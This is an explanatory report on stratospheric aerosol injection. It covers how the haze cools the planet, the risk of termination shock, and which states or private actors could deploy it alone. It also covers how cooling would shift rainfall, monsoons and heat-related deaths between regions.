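# Unilateral use of stratospheric aerosols to cool the planet, and who decides which risks are acceptable

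## What is stratospheric aerosol injection, and why does one country's use affect all?

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is a proposed method of cooling the whole Earth. Aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that turns into them, at a height of about 20 km, and the resulting haze would reflect a small part of the incoming sunlight back to space. SAI is the most studied kind of solar geoengineering, the name for all methods that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight (many scientists prefer "solar radiation modification"). The idea dates from the 1960s. It gained some prominence in 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for research on it, but it stayed on the fringes of climate science for years afterwards (Talati 2025, *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*).

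No state, company or other body has ever used SAI on a scale that would change the climate. Cutting emissions works only if many countries do it, and each has a reason to leave the effort to the others. But SAI may be cheap enough for a single large state to carry out alone, and the cooling would reach every other country, including those that had objected or had not been consulted.

### How the particles cool the surface

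The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it as infrared radiation, and over the long run the gains and losses roughly balance. Radiative forcing is the change in this balance caused by an outside factor, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). A positive forcing warms the planet and a negative one cools it. The carbon dioxide that people have added since pre-industrial times causes a forcing of about 2.3 W/m², according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences.

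Sunlight arrives at about 340 W/m², averaged over the whole globe, and the Earth already reflects roughly 30 per cent of it. Raising that share by one percentage point would produce a forcing of about −3.4 W/m², more than enough to cancel the forcing from carbon dioxide. A very thin haze that dims the sun by a per cent or so would therefore be sufficient.

Most proposals use sulphur dioxide, which volcanoes also emit. Over about a month, chemical reactions in the stratosphere turn the gas into fine sulphate particles, which scatter sunlight well as long as they stay small. Winds spread them across the hemisphere within a few months. Rain and cloud remove particles from the lower atmosphere in days or weeks, but in the stratosphere they typically last one to two years, which is the main reason for injecting the gas so high. Earth's energy balance changes almost at once. Surface temperature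 responds within a couple of years, but the deep ocean takes centuries to adjust fully.

Particles released near the equator can reach both hemispheres, while those released further north or south mostly stay in the hemisphere where they were released. Recent modelling studies tend to simulate injection at 30° North and 30° South together because this cools the globe more evenly than injection at the equator.

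The best natural example is Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which erupted in June 1991 and put 15 to 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The Earth's surface cooled by up to about 0.3 °C, and the effect faded over a few years.

The Royal Society estimates that 1 °C of lasting cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes a year. Pinatubo's single eruption released a similar amount but gave only 0.3 °C of cooling, because volcanic particles fall out before the ocean has had time to respond. Injecting that amount every year would maintain the haze, which would keep drawing heat out of the water and give 1 °C or more. In climate models, only about half of the full response to a sustained forcing arrives within ten years.

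The eruption is also a limited guide to continuous injection. When sulphur dioxide keeps arriving in air that already holds particles, the particles grow larger, and larger ones reflect less light per tonne and fall faster. Each extra tonne therefore cools less, although simulations suggest that this effect becomes serious only above 10 to 20 million tonnes a year. Pinatubo confirms that the mechanism works and lets modellers check their simulations against a real event, but it doesn't establish how much sulphur dioxide a given amount of cooling would require. When researchers ran the same injection of 20 million tonnes a year through five climate models, the forcing ranged from −0.8 to −2 W/m², a 2.5-fold range. The uncertainty in carbon dioxide's forcing is about 12 per cent either way.

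### Why the cooling needs constant renewal

The haze would disappear much sooner than the carbon dioxide whose warming it masks. If particles have a lifetime of one year, 37 per cent of a batch remains after a year and less than 5 per cent after three. Natural processes remove about 40 per cent of a pulse of carbon dioxide in 20 years and a further 20 per cent within a century, but some 20 per cent is still in the air after a thousand years. Holding the temperature down with SAI would therefore require repeated flights to replace the particles until carbon dioxide had fallen far enough to make the haze unnecessary.

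How long stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would have to continue depends on policy. In the mildest case, which researchers call peak-shaving, countries cut emissions hard, remove carbon dioxide from the air, and use SAI only while the temperature would otherwise exceed a target. Even this could last decades to centuries. Nobody could know at the start how long, because that depends on future emissions, removal technologies that do not yet exist at scale, and how sensitive the climate turns out to be. If emissions don't fall, the dose has to rise every year to keep the temperature level.

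SAI also does nothing about carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep absorbing it and becoming more acidic, with the same harm to marine life. It weakens evaporation and rainfall more than an equal amount of cooling through lower greenhouse gas levels would, so an operator could restore the average temperature or the average rainfall, but not both. The Royal Society therefore repeats the judgement of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, that the method could at best supplement emission cuts.

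Because the particles must be renewed, they would be gone within a few years if a large programme stopped and nobody restarted it. The warming they had masked would then return quickly, which is known as termination shock. At least half of it would return within ten years, and the climate would be close to its unmasked state after one to two decades. If SAI had been masking 1 °C, the world would warm by 0.5 °C or more in the first decade, on top of any further warming from greenhouse gases. Species and ecosystems that might adapt to the same warming over a century would have far less time.

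According to the Royal Society, a sudden stop would produce faster warming than any in recent decades if the aerosols were masking more than about 0.4 °C of warming. A break of a few months to a year, followed by a restart, should do little harm, because some of the haze survives and the ocean responds slowly. The risk therefore depends on whether anyone is able and willing to resume within about a year. A programme that relies on one government's aircraft and budget looks less likely to manage this than one that several states could take over, though shared programmes are also vulnerable because a partner may withdraw.

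### Acting alone, in a small group, or together

Three forms of deployment recur in the debate, and they differ in whose consent the operators obtain. In unilateral deployment, one state or other actor goes ahead without broad international agreement. In small-coalition deployment, a few states act together without seeking the consent of the rest. In multilateral deployment, states widely agree on whether to cool, by how much and for how long. The number of operators does not determine the type, since a single air force could do all the flying in a multilateral programme.

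Whether countries consent to injection is also separate from how well it is designed, though discussions often confuse the two. The Royal Society's favourable findings concern what it calls "globally-coordinated" use, which combines injection in both hemispheres, scientific guidance, wide international agreement and a commitment to continue for decades or longer. It contrasts this with use by a single nation in a limited area, which could disturb rainfall far away. But in principle, one state with access to bases in both hemispheres could use the better design, and countries could broadly agree on a bad one to secure a deal.

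Most of the modelling assumes that countries coordinate. SAPEA's *Solar radiation modification* (2024), an evidence review by European academies for the European Commission, similarly criticises simulations of SAI for generally leaving out the social and political conditions that a real programme would need. The forecast benefits apply to unilateral use only to the extent that the state adopts the same design and keeps to it.

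Under any of the three arrangements, the haze would spread beyond the borders of the state that released it, and other states could not avoid the altered climate. They would also find it hard to show how the injections had affected them. The Royal Society illustrates this with four simulations of the temperature in Beijing, all with the same greenhouse gases and the same SAI programme from the mid-2030s, differing only in natural variability. Over ten-year periods, some show warming and others cooling, both before and after the injections begin. Detecting the effect on surface temperature with confidence might take decades, and detecting the effect on rainfall is harder still. Governments would therefore have to argue about gains and losses long before measurements could settle the matter.

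### Why the question is pressing now

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly 200 countries agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Warming averaged about 1.24 °C from 2015 to 2024 and reached about 1.6 °C in 2024 alone. On 2 September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published *Limiting Overshoot*, the first assessment in which a UN agency stated without qualification that the world will pass the limit, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says world must navigate 'reality' of 1.5C overshoot* (2026). The world will probably pass it within the next few years, according to *UN report sets out path to return below 1.5°C* (2026) from Newcastle University, where one of the assessment's co-authors is a professor. Even on an optimistic reading of governments' pledges, warming would peak at 1.8 °C, the Climate Centre's *UN urges faster action to set world on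 course* (2026) reports. UNEP recommends "overshoot, peak and decline", which means keeping the excess small and short, then bringing the temperature back below 1.5 °C.

Peak-shaving would flatten that curve. Holding the temperature at 1.5 °C through a peak of 1.8 °C would mean masking 0.3 °C of warming. At the Royal Society's rates, that would take roughly 2.4 to 4.8 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, between about an eighth and a third of what Pinatubo released. The masked warming would also be below the 0.4 °C threshold for a severe termination shock. This is the most modest version of SAI anyone is likely to propose, and it depends on pledges that governments may not keep.

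UNEP's assessment leaves out solar geoengineering. SRM360, a specialist news site, thinks the omission was deliberate. It quotes Michael Thompson of the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, who wrote that "silence in an assessment is itself consequential" because the option then develops by default. Janos Pasztor, former director of the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative, told the site that only emission cuts and carbon removal count as solutions. These views are compatible, since someone can believe that SAI is not a solution and still want governments to discuss who may use it.

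Funding is growing faster than regulation. Britain has committed £57 million through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and £10 million through another research council, which the Royal Society believes is the largest national commitment in the world. ARIA is funding 22 projects, five of which include small outdoor experiments. The Quadrature Climate Foundation, a London philanthropy, plans to spend $40 million over three years. Stardust Solutions, a start-up developing its own reflective particle that it hopes to sell to governments, has raised $60 million. Talati, who sits on ARIA's oversight committee, criticises the company for working without outside supervision.

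In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended a closed three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberately intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more public but remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

No international body has agreed authority to decide any of this. Talati finds none that is both able and willing to govern even the research. States have twice proposed resolutions on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly, where UN members discuss environmental policy, but adopted neither (Lazard 2026, *Planetary Power*).

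On 3 December 2026, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) still described use of the technology as a choice the world had yet to make. Even tiny tests have struggled to go ahead. In 2014, Harvard researchers first proposed SCoPEx, a balloon experiment that would have released a few kilograms of material into the stratosphere. They called off an equipment trial in Sweden in 2021 after Sami leaders opposed it, and the project ended in March 2024 with nothing released.

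Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out the work needed to reduce the technical uncertainties of sulphur-based SAI, with three phases of research before a final phase of monitored cooling. Run one after another, the first three phases would take 10 to 22 years and cost between about $370 million and $1.4 billion. A government willing to proceed without waiting for the results of each phase could start sooner, limited mainly by how quickly it could obtain suitable aircraft.

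## Who could cool the planet alone?

The number of governments that could obtain suitable aircraft depends on how much cooling they want. A rich individual could put a few tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere this year. Cooling the whole planet by 1 °C and keeping it there would take a large purpose-built fleet and roughly two decades of preparation. Some people say almost any country could do it and others say only two could, usually because they have different amounts of cooling in mind, and sometimes different amounts of opposition.

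### What each amount of cooling would take

SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* (2024) describes the smallest case, a stunt in which someone releases 5 tonnes of sulphur dioxide from a business jet to force the subject onto the international agenda. Buying and converting the jet would cost around $30 million, and the operation would need only one airfield. Injection high over the subtropics cools the Earth by about 0.1 °C for each million tonnes a year, so even if the owner repeated the flight annually, 5 tonnes would cool it by only about half a millionth of a degree.

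A programme over the Arctic could use existing airliners, because the stratosphere begins at about 18 km near the equator but under 10 km near the poles. To lower the global average temperature by 0.1 °C, operators would release about 2 million tonnes of material a year from modified jets such as the Boeing 777. Fitting tanks and nozzles and building airbases would take at least a decade, and the flying would then cost a few billion dollars a year.

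Wake Smith, a Yale researcher, has estimated the cost of a larger version covering both poles. According to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), it would mean doubling the size of airports such as Stockholm, St Petersburg and Anchorage and building two more in Chile and Argentina, at about $15 billion upfront. One fleet could serve both poles, since their summers alternate. Smith thought only the largest economies could pay for the larger version.

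Efficient global cooling needs particles at about 20 km over the tropics or subtropics, and no existing aircraft can carry a heavy load that high. Smith and Wagner (2018) discussed the alternatives with manufacturers for *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*. Business jets can reach only about 16 km, even after modification. Fighters have reached 18 km in record-setting climbs but can't stay there. NASA's research aircraft can fly high enough but carry only about a tonne, so each tonne would cost at least 30 times as much to deliver as with a purpose-built tanker. Balloons would cost about 28 times as much as the tanker, and rockets at least 50 times as much.

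So they sketched a new aircraft that would weigh about as much as an Airbus A321, with double the wing area and four engines instead of two. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulphur. Burning the sulphur on board would produce twice its weight in sulphur dioxide, so the load would be half as heavy as if the aircraft carried the gas itself. Each flight would last about five hours, including one hour releasing gas at altitude. Development would take about seven years and cost $2.35 billion, including an arbitrary doubling of the airframe budget to allow for overruns.

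The proposed programme is deliberately slow and would only halve the rate of warming. In the first year, 8 aircraft would fly from two bases and release 0.2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. By the fifteenth year, 95 aircraft would make about 60,000 flights from four bases, releasing 3 million tonnes to cool the planet by 0.3 °C.

Cooling the planet by a full degree is a much larger job, which SRM360 estimates would take about 12 million tonnes a year from hundreds of new aircraft. In *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020), Smith estimated a cost of about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. Smith (2024) advised modellers to assume roughly two decades between a funded decision and the target cooling, because manufacturers would first have to design, certify and build the whole fleet. A government that wanted 1 °C of cooling by 2050 would therefore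 have to commit the money by about 2030.

| Programme | Sulphur dioxide | Aircraft | Altitude | Bases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token release | 5 tonnes, once | One converted business jet | Up to about 16 km | One | About $30 million, once |
| Arctic programme, 0.1 °C | About 2 million tonnes a year | Modified airliners | About 13 km | Enlarged northern airports | A few billion dollars a year |
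| Slow global start, 0.3 °C after 15 years | 0.2 rising to 3 million tonnes a year | 8 rising to 95 new tankers | About 20 km | Two rising to four, at 15° and 30° North and South | $0.3 billion rising to $4.1 billion a year |
| Global cooling of 1 °C | About 12 million tonnes a year | Hundreds of new tankers | About 20 km | Tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres | About $18 billion a year |

These costs are less certain than their agreement suggests, because Smith helped produce nearly all of the estimates. Students at Delft University of Technology, who designed a similar aircraft, estimated about $4,000 a tonne, compared with his $1,400, and $14 billion for development. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection*, a review of earlier estimates, finds that 2 W/m² of cooling could cost as much as $100 billion a year. That is about $60 billion a year per degree if, as Smith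 and Wagner assume, each W/m² cools the planet by 0.8 °C.

The physics is uncertain too. In *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, an interview with Dakota Gruener of Reflective, Roberts (2026) mentions a factor-of-two disagreement over basic aerosol behaviour. If sulphate cooled half as well as Smith and Wagner assumed, their 15-year cost estimate would rise from about $36 billion to $69 billion. Flying higher, where particles last longer, doesn't lower the cost. Physics World reports that Smith and colleagues estimated the cheapest way to reach 25 km at about $71 billion a year for 1 °C of cooling.

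Even the high cost estimates are small beside the budget of a great power. The United States spent about $916 billion on defence in 2023. Cooling the planet by a degree would be too expensive for a poor country but not for a rich one.

### From ten capable states to two

In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) ask which states could cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050 without substantial help and against strong opposition. They call this a PLUS (planetary, large-scale, uninterrupted and speedy) deployment. It would cool the planet by about 0.5 °C a decade, more than twice as fast as the world is now warming. They do not consider it sensible, but they study it because some influential commentators contemplate something close to it, and because it is the most extreme deployment that seems politically realistic.

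Horton and colleagues begin with aircraft. Cooling the planet would take 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year (twice that weight as sulphur dioxide) and a fleet of between just under a hundred and several hundred aircraft. Only established aerospace companies can design and build the airframes and engines, and these companies are based in ten states: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. The companies depend on their home governments for money and orders. Horton and colleagues conclude that the companies would not build the fleet against a government's wishes and would almost certainly build it if asked.

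The operator would also need airfields in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. Six of the ten countries have access now: the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Russia, China and Brazil. Russia's access depends on its airbase in Syria and the Wagner Group's presence in Africa, so it may not last. India may be close enough to the equator to meet this need. Germany, Japan and Canada lack access, but Horton and colleagues think these countries might gain it through their wealth and influence, so they consider geography a minor obstacle.

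A country that relies on a base abroad does not seem to be acting alone, since the host can withdraw the base. Smith and Wagner pointed out that no country comes close to stretching from 30° North to 30° South, which in the Americas means from Houston to the northern tip of Uruguay, and that an efficient programme would need several governments to coordinate. An operator could fly every mission from one equatorial island, but the longer flights would roughly double both the fleet and the cost.

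Horton and colleagues cut the list from ten countries to two on the basis of power. They assume that the world will have two superpowers until at least the middle of the century. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy was worth about $33 trillion in 2023, the United States' about $27 trillion, and India's, the third largest, $13 trillion. They argue that only China and the United States have enough economic, military and diplomatic weight to continue cooling the planet while others try to stop them, and that either could stop any of the other eight. Their example is India, whose large drug industry relies on ingredients from China that Beijing could cut off with little harm to itself.

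A PLUS deployment would therefore probably happen if Washington and Beijing both wanted it and probably wouldn't if both objected. If they disagreed, Horton and colleagues think nobody can predict who would prevail. Neither government has an official position on SAI.

To test this reasoning, they look at three Cold War disputes over shared spaces. Research in Antarctica went ahead after both superpowers backed it, and Argentina, Chile and Australia dropped their objections to the diplomatic formula that allowed it. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere stopped after both superpowers opposed them. In Project West Ford, the US Air Force wanted to put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy it, the Americans launched it anyway in 1963, and the legal argument ended in a compromise that no state has formally invoked.

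Three chosen cases can only illustrate a pattern, and the nuclear one fits the thesis poorly. The superpowers signed their ban on atmospheric tests in 1963, but two weaker states kept testing, France until 1974 and China until 1980. In those 11 to 17 years, Smith and Wagner's slow programme would have reached 0.2 to 0.3 °C of cooling. However, SAI would be easier to obstruct than a bomb test, because a test is over in moments and SAI needs daily flights from bases that everyone can find.

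*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (November 2026), published by Harvard's Salata Institute, also reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

### Why economists thought it would be easy

Others reached the opposite view by considering the cost. Barrett (2008), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, contrasted cutting emissions, which is expensive and needs broad cooperation, with reflecting sunlight, which is inexpensive and which a single country could do alone. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, held that it was so cheap that one state could essentially do it alone if it believed itself to be in peril. Smith and Wagner wrote that dozens of countries had the expertise and the money, and that around 50 had military budgets above $3 billion a year.

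Smith put his name to a count of "dozens of countries" in 2018 and a count of two in 2025 because the questions were different. He had not changed his mind about how to get sulphur into the stratosphere.

The 2018 and 2025 programmes differ in dose and in who builds the aircraft. The 2018 programme averages $2.25 billion a year and cools the planet by 0.3 °C after 15 years, while the 2025 one reaches 1 °C by mid-century. Smith and Wagner expected the big manufacturers to take little interest in such a short production run, so they looked to designers of experimental aircraft, who would fit modified versions of existing engines. On that view, a country without an aerospace industry could order a fleet. Horton and colleagues count only states that could produce the fleet themselves, because they argue that the supplier's government would have the final say.

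The most important difference between these views is how they treat opposition. Barrett and Weitzman base their claim on cost, and it holds well enough for a country that has a willing supplier if nobody powerful tries to stop it. Horton and colleagues define acting alone as acting against determined resistance. A medium-sized economy could plausibly pay for a modest global programme, but whether it could keep one going depends on how strongly the rest of the world objected. A small dose might not provoke much of a response.

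A country able to act alone might also not want to. In SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* (2024), Horton argues that the benefits of acting alone would be delayed, uncertain and spread across the whole world, while the operator would immediately face the drawbacks, including possible sanctions or worse. He thinks a powerful country that wanted SAI would be more likely to look for partners. Horton is extending his own earlier argument here, so this adds a reason but no independent evidence.

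### Starting lower, smaller or more slowly

Since 2025 researchers have challenged the assumption that stratospheric aerosol injection must wait for new aircraft. *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft* (Duffey, Henry and colleagues, 2025) reports 41 short simulations in a British climate model, which varied the height, latitude and season of injection. Releasing sulphur dioxide at 13 km and 60° North and South, only in the sunlit season, produced 35 per cent as much radiative forcing per tonne as year-round injection at 20 km and 30°. The researchers warn that the lower technical barrier could let more actors take part, allow an earlier start and perhaps increase the risk of unilateral use.

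Temperature responds more strongly than that figure implies. Duffey, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three climate models in *The global climate response to High-Latitude Low-Altitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*. In a commentary on the results, *SAI: How Low Can You Go?* (2026), Duffey explains that injection at 13 km is close to half as effective at lowering the global average temperature as injection at 21 km in the subtropics, and that injection at 15 km would be about 65 per cent as effective. A given change in the energy balance near the poles affects the global average temperature more than the same change elsewhere, partly because of feedbacks involving ice.

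Existing jets would therefore make it much easier to begin, but they are a poor way to reach 1 °C. At half the efficiency, SRM360's 12 million tonnes a year becomes about 24 million, above the 10 to 20 million tonnes at which particle growth starts to waste much of each extra tonne. The cooling would also be stronger towards the poles. In the tropics alone, Duffey puts the method at a third to a half of the efficiency of high-altitude injection. A hot, low-lying country near the equator, the sort of endangered state Weitzman's argument brings to mind, would thus get the least cooling from the easiest version to fly.

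Horton and colleagues limit their own conclusion in a similar way, suggesting that the politics may depend more on the ability to start a programme than to complete one. A state might release enough to affect the stratosphere worldwide but little enough to argue that it was doing its neighbours no significant harm. All ten states they consider technically capable could do this, and the superpowers might not care enough to intervene. Once flights began, governments' positions would probably shift in a direction nobody can predict.

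A slow deployment could not be hidden, because even the first year of Smith and Wagner's scenario involves about 4,000 flights by aircraft the size of airliners.

### Companies and wealthy individuals

An older worry is that a billionaire might try to cool the planet without anyone's permission. The literature calls such a person a "Greenfinger", after the Bond villain Goldfinger. Smith wrote in 2020 that a programme with a substantial effect on the climate would be well beyond the means of individuals and small states. Horton and colleagues allow that the largest corporations and richest people might be able to afford one, but argue that no aerospace company would build the aircraft without its government's consent. That argument is weaker if second-hand airliners would work, though a private operator would still need airports, airspace and fuel, all of which governments can deny.

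*Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner, 2019) explored how private groups might bypass the aerospace industry by sending up large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. This would be expensive. At Smith and Wagner's figure of about $40,000 a tonne for balloons, sending up a million tonnes a year, enough for roughly 0.1 °C of cooling, would cost $40 billion annually.

Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits" to the public, already works this way on a tiny scale, releasing sulphur dioxide from weather balloons. SRM360 judges that these flights, like the business-jet stunt, are controversial but have a trivial effect on the climate, and that the method cannot feasibly grow. The flights matter because they show that a small firm can begin putting material into the stratosphere before any international body has decided whether to allow it.

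Three Israeli scientists, two of whom had worked at the country's nuclear research centre, founded Stardust Solutions in 2023. The company has a laboratory in Ness Ziona and about 25 staff. It raised $60 million in 2025, having earlier raised $15 million. It has designed two particles to replace sulphate. One is amorphous silica with a coating that keeps it from reacting with gases in the air, and the other is a silica shell around a core of calcium carbonate. Stardust says these particles would avoid the ozone loss and acid rain that sulphate can cause.

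Stardust projects that 10 million tonnes of its particles, spread over several years, would lower temperatures by 1.5 °C, and that the first phases would cost about $10 billion. That implies several times more cooling per tonne than sulphate provides. In May 2026, after much criticism of its secrecy, the company published two white papers and six preprints with university researchers. Horton and colleagues consider solid particles a less certain prospect than sulphate because research would have to succeed before anyone could develop them with confidence.

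Stardust says it will not deploy on its own. In documents from April 2026, it limits itself to research, including tests planned for that year, and says any deployment must rest on international decision-making. But a company policy does not bind a future owner or customer, and Stardust's business depends on some government eventually wanting to buy. Smith and Wagner argued in 2018 that commercial profit must play no part in deciding whether, when or how to use SAI.

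Janos Pasztor, whom Stardust hired to advise on governance, has warned that without strong regulation a billionaire close to a government, particularly the US government, could start cooling the planet with no international discussion. Based on Horton and colleagues' analysis, this is the private scenario most worth worrying about, because a superpower's backing would supply what a lone billionaire lacks.

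## How would the effects differ between countries?

If a government used stratospheric aerosols to lower the global average temperature by 1 °C, some countries would cool by more than that and others by less, and rainfall would also change. The differences would depend on where and in which season the operator injected the aerosols, and how much it injected. Which countries count as worse off also depends on the climate researchers use for comparison.

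### Why dimming the sun does not undo greenhouse warming

Carbon dioxide traps heat day and night, in every season and at every latitude, but a reflective haze works only where the sun is shining. The haze therefore has the most effect in the tropics and almost none in the polar winter. If an operator dimmed sunlight evenly until the global average temperature returned to an earlier level, the tropics would be cooler than they were at that earlier time and the poles would be warmer.

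Carbon dioxide absorbs heat within the atmosphere, which slightly reduces rainfall even before the surface warms. The warming then increases rainfall by a larger amount. Dimming sunlight with aerosols cancels the increase from warming but not the initial reduction. In the simulations behind *The Choice of Baseline Period Influences the Assessments of the Outcomes* (2023), each degree of greenhouse warming raised global rainfall by 2.0 per cent, and each degree of aerosol cooling lowered it by 2.9 per cent. At those rates, offsetting 1 °C of warming would return the world to its old temperature with 0.9 per cent less rain.

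Sulphate particles also absorb infrared radiation, which warms the lower stratosphere. This warming makes the air below more stable, so less of it rises and forms rain. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) cites earlier work that isolated this heating in a climate model and confirmed that it suppresses rain. The size of the overall rainfall response still varies widely among global models.

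### Cooling one hemisphere moves the tropical rain

The tropical rain belt lies near the equator, where winds from the two hemispheres meet and warm, moist air rises. When one hemisphere cools, high-altitude winds carry more heat towards it and low-level winds carry more moisture away from it, so the belt shifts towards the warmer hemisphere. The Sahel, the dry strip along the southern edge of the Sahara, depends on the belt reaching it each summer, so a small shift south can leave it without rain.

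Drought in the Sahel between the 1970s and 1990s killed up to 250,000 people and created 10 million refugees, according to Haywood, Jones and colleagues (2013) in *Asymmetric forcing from stratospheric aerosols impacts Sahelian rainfall*. After removing slower trends from rainfall records for 1900 to 2010, they found that three of the Sahel's four driest summers (1913, 1983 and 1984) came soon after eruptions that put most of their particles into the northern stratosphere: Katmai in Alaska in 1912 and El Chichón in Mexico in 1982.

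Two volcanic eruptions are too few to establish an effect on rainfall in the Sahel, so researchers used a British climate model to simulate injecting 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from 2020 to 2070, once into the Northern Hemisphere only and once into the Southern only. Both simulations cooled the globe by 0.7 to 0.8 °C, and about 85 per cent of the haze stayed in the hemisphere where it was injected. Rainfall in the Sahel was below normal in 11 of the 50 years without injection, 44 with northern injection and 1 with southern injection.

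Northern injection cut plant growth by 60 to 100 per cent in a band of the Sahel that included Niger, Mali, Burkina Faso, Senegal, Chad and Sudan. Southern injection more than doubled plant growth there, but north-east Brazil lost much of its rain and vegetation. The two programmes had almost the same effect on the global average.

The exact counts come from one model, which Haywood and colleagues think probably understates the effect, because Sahel rainfall responds less to Atlantic temperatures in the model than in observations. The direction of the shift is better supported. Kallihosur and Bala (2026) report that previous studies also found that the rain belt moves away from a cooled hemisphere, and that less rain falls in that hemisphere's summer monsoons.

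Injecting aerosols into both hemispheres largely avoids the problem. In Haywood and colleagues' model, balanced injection gave the Sahel roughly the average of the results from injecting into each hemisphere alone. A northern power without southern bases would find this harder, so access to airfields would affect who suffers drought as well as the cost.

### Who gains and who loses from balanced cooling

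Irvine, Emanuel and colleagues (2019) asked in *Halving warming with idealized solar geoengineering moderates key climate hazards* how much land would be worse off if solar geoengineering offset only half of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They used a model with 25 km grid cells, fine enough to simulate tropical cyclones, and represented the aerosols by dimming the sun by 1 per cent. For each patch of land, they measured how far the climate moved from the present one with and without the dimming. They called the change exacerbated where dimming significantly increased that distance, and moderated where it significantly reduced it.

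Temperatures moved closer to present levels everywhere on land. Water availability, measured as rainfall minus evaporation, moved closer on 26 per cent of the land and further away on 0.4 per cent. The heaviest five-day rainfall of the year moved closer on 42 per cent and further away on 0.4 per cent. Doubling carbon dioxide raised the total power of tropical cyclones by 17.6 per cent, and dimming cut the increase to 2.4 per cent.

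Dimming made no statistically significant difference to water availability on about 73 per cent of the land, so the finding that very few places clearly lose does not mean that nearly every place gains. In 12 other models, the share of land with worse water availability ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 per cent. In western South America and South Africa, more of these models showed a worsening than an improvement. However, the regions where water availability moved further from its present level became wetter, so the study gives little support to the common fear that moderate cooling would cause drought.

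Irvine and colleagues warn against concluding that no region would face greater risks in practice. They simulated an even dimming of the sun, which leaves out the stratospheric heating that sulphate causes, and they did not examine sea-level rise. They also counted any movement away from the present climate as harmful, even where people might welcome it.

In *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024) combined a climate model with an existing analysis of how death rates in 40 countries vary with temperature to estimate deaths in 24,378 regions in 2080. They estimated that in a world 2.5 °C warmer than the pre-industrial one, 1 °C of cooling would prevent more than 400,000 deaths a year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from 1.2 million additional deaths to 2.7 million fewer.

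In this estimate, cooling would lower death rates in hot, poor regions and raise them in cold, rich ones, because it prevents deaths from heat but adds deaths from cold. Each degree of cooling would lower Delhi's annual death rate by 4 per 100,000 people and raise Boston's by 14, although the uncertainty range for each city includes zero. Death rates would fall for 65 per cent of the world's population and rise for 35 per cent.

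Sulphate would also add to air pollution and damage the ozone layer. Using an earlier estimate, Harding and colleagues put the resulting deaths at about 26,000 a year for 1 °C of cooling. Their central estimate of the lives saved by cooling is about 13 times as large, but once they included the uncertainty, the chance that the benefits exceeded these direct harms was only 61 per cent.

The result also depends on the simulation. When Harding and colleagues repeated the work with a model that simulated sulphur dioxide injections at four latitudes, the benefit in the 2050s shrank to 0.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people for each degree of cooling, with a range from 10 fewer to 9 more. One reason is that these injections spread the cooling more evenly between the equator and the poles, whereas uniform dimming overcools the tropics. Modellers usually treat that overcooling as a flaw, but most people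 live in or near the tropics, and heat kills many of them. Harding and colleagues point out that equal cooling is not objectively the right goal, and that concern for welfare or justice could favour cooling the tropics more.

### Monsoons and crops

India gets about 80 per cent of its annual rain from the summer monsoon. *South Asian Summer Monsoon under stratospheric aerosol intervention* (Asutosh, Tilmes and colleagues, 2025) simulated a very large programme, in which 30 to 40 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year offset 3 to 4 °C of warming by 2070–2090. Without the aerosols, summer rain over India rose by about 15 per cent compared with 2010–2030, because warmer air holds more moisture. With the aerosols, it fell by about 11.6 per cent. The simulated programme balanced the temperature between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles, but rain still declined over most of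 northern and central India and increased in the south.

Asutosh and colleagues attribute the drying mainly to heating of the lower stratosphere, which exceeded 8 °C in the tropics and weakened the high-altitude winds that help drive the monsoon. If they are right, a particle that absorbed less heat might avoid much of the drying. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* casts some doubt on this explanation, since its simulations show no change in tropical circulation that is independent of surface temperature.

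He, Peng and Yu (2025), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Does Not Cause Stronger Asian Monsoon Drying*, found that in six climate models, injection near the equator reduced Asian monsoon rain no more than cutting greenhouse gases did. On this account, much of the "lost" rain is extra rain that warming would have brought, and any policy that prevented the warming would forgo it. In the Indian figures, if today's rainfall is 100, the hotter world has 115 and the world with SAI has about 88. Cutting emissions enough to keep today's temperature would presumably forgo the 15-point increase but avoid the further 12-point loss. He and colleagues' results suggest that this further loss is not a general feature of SAI, while results from the single model that Asutosh and colleagues used suggest that it could be large.

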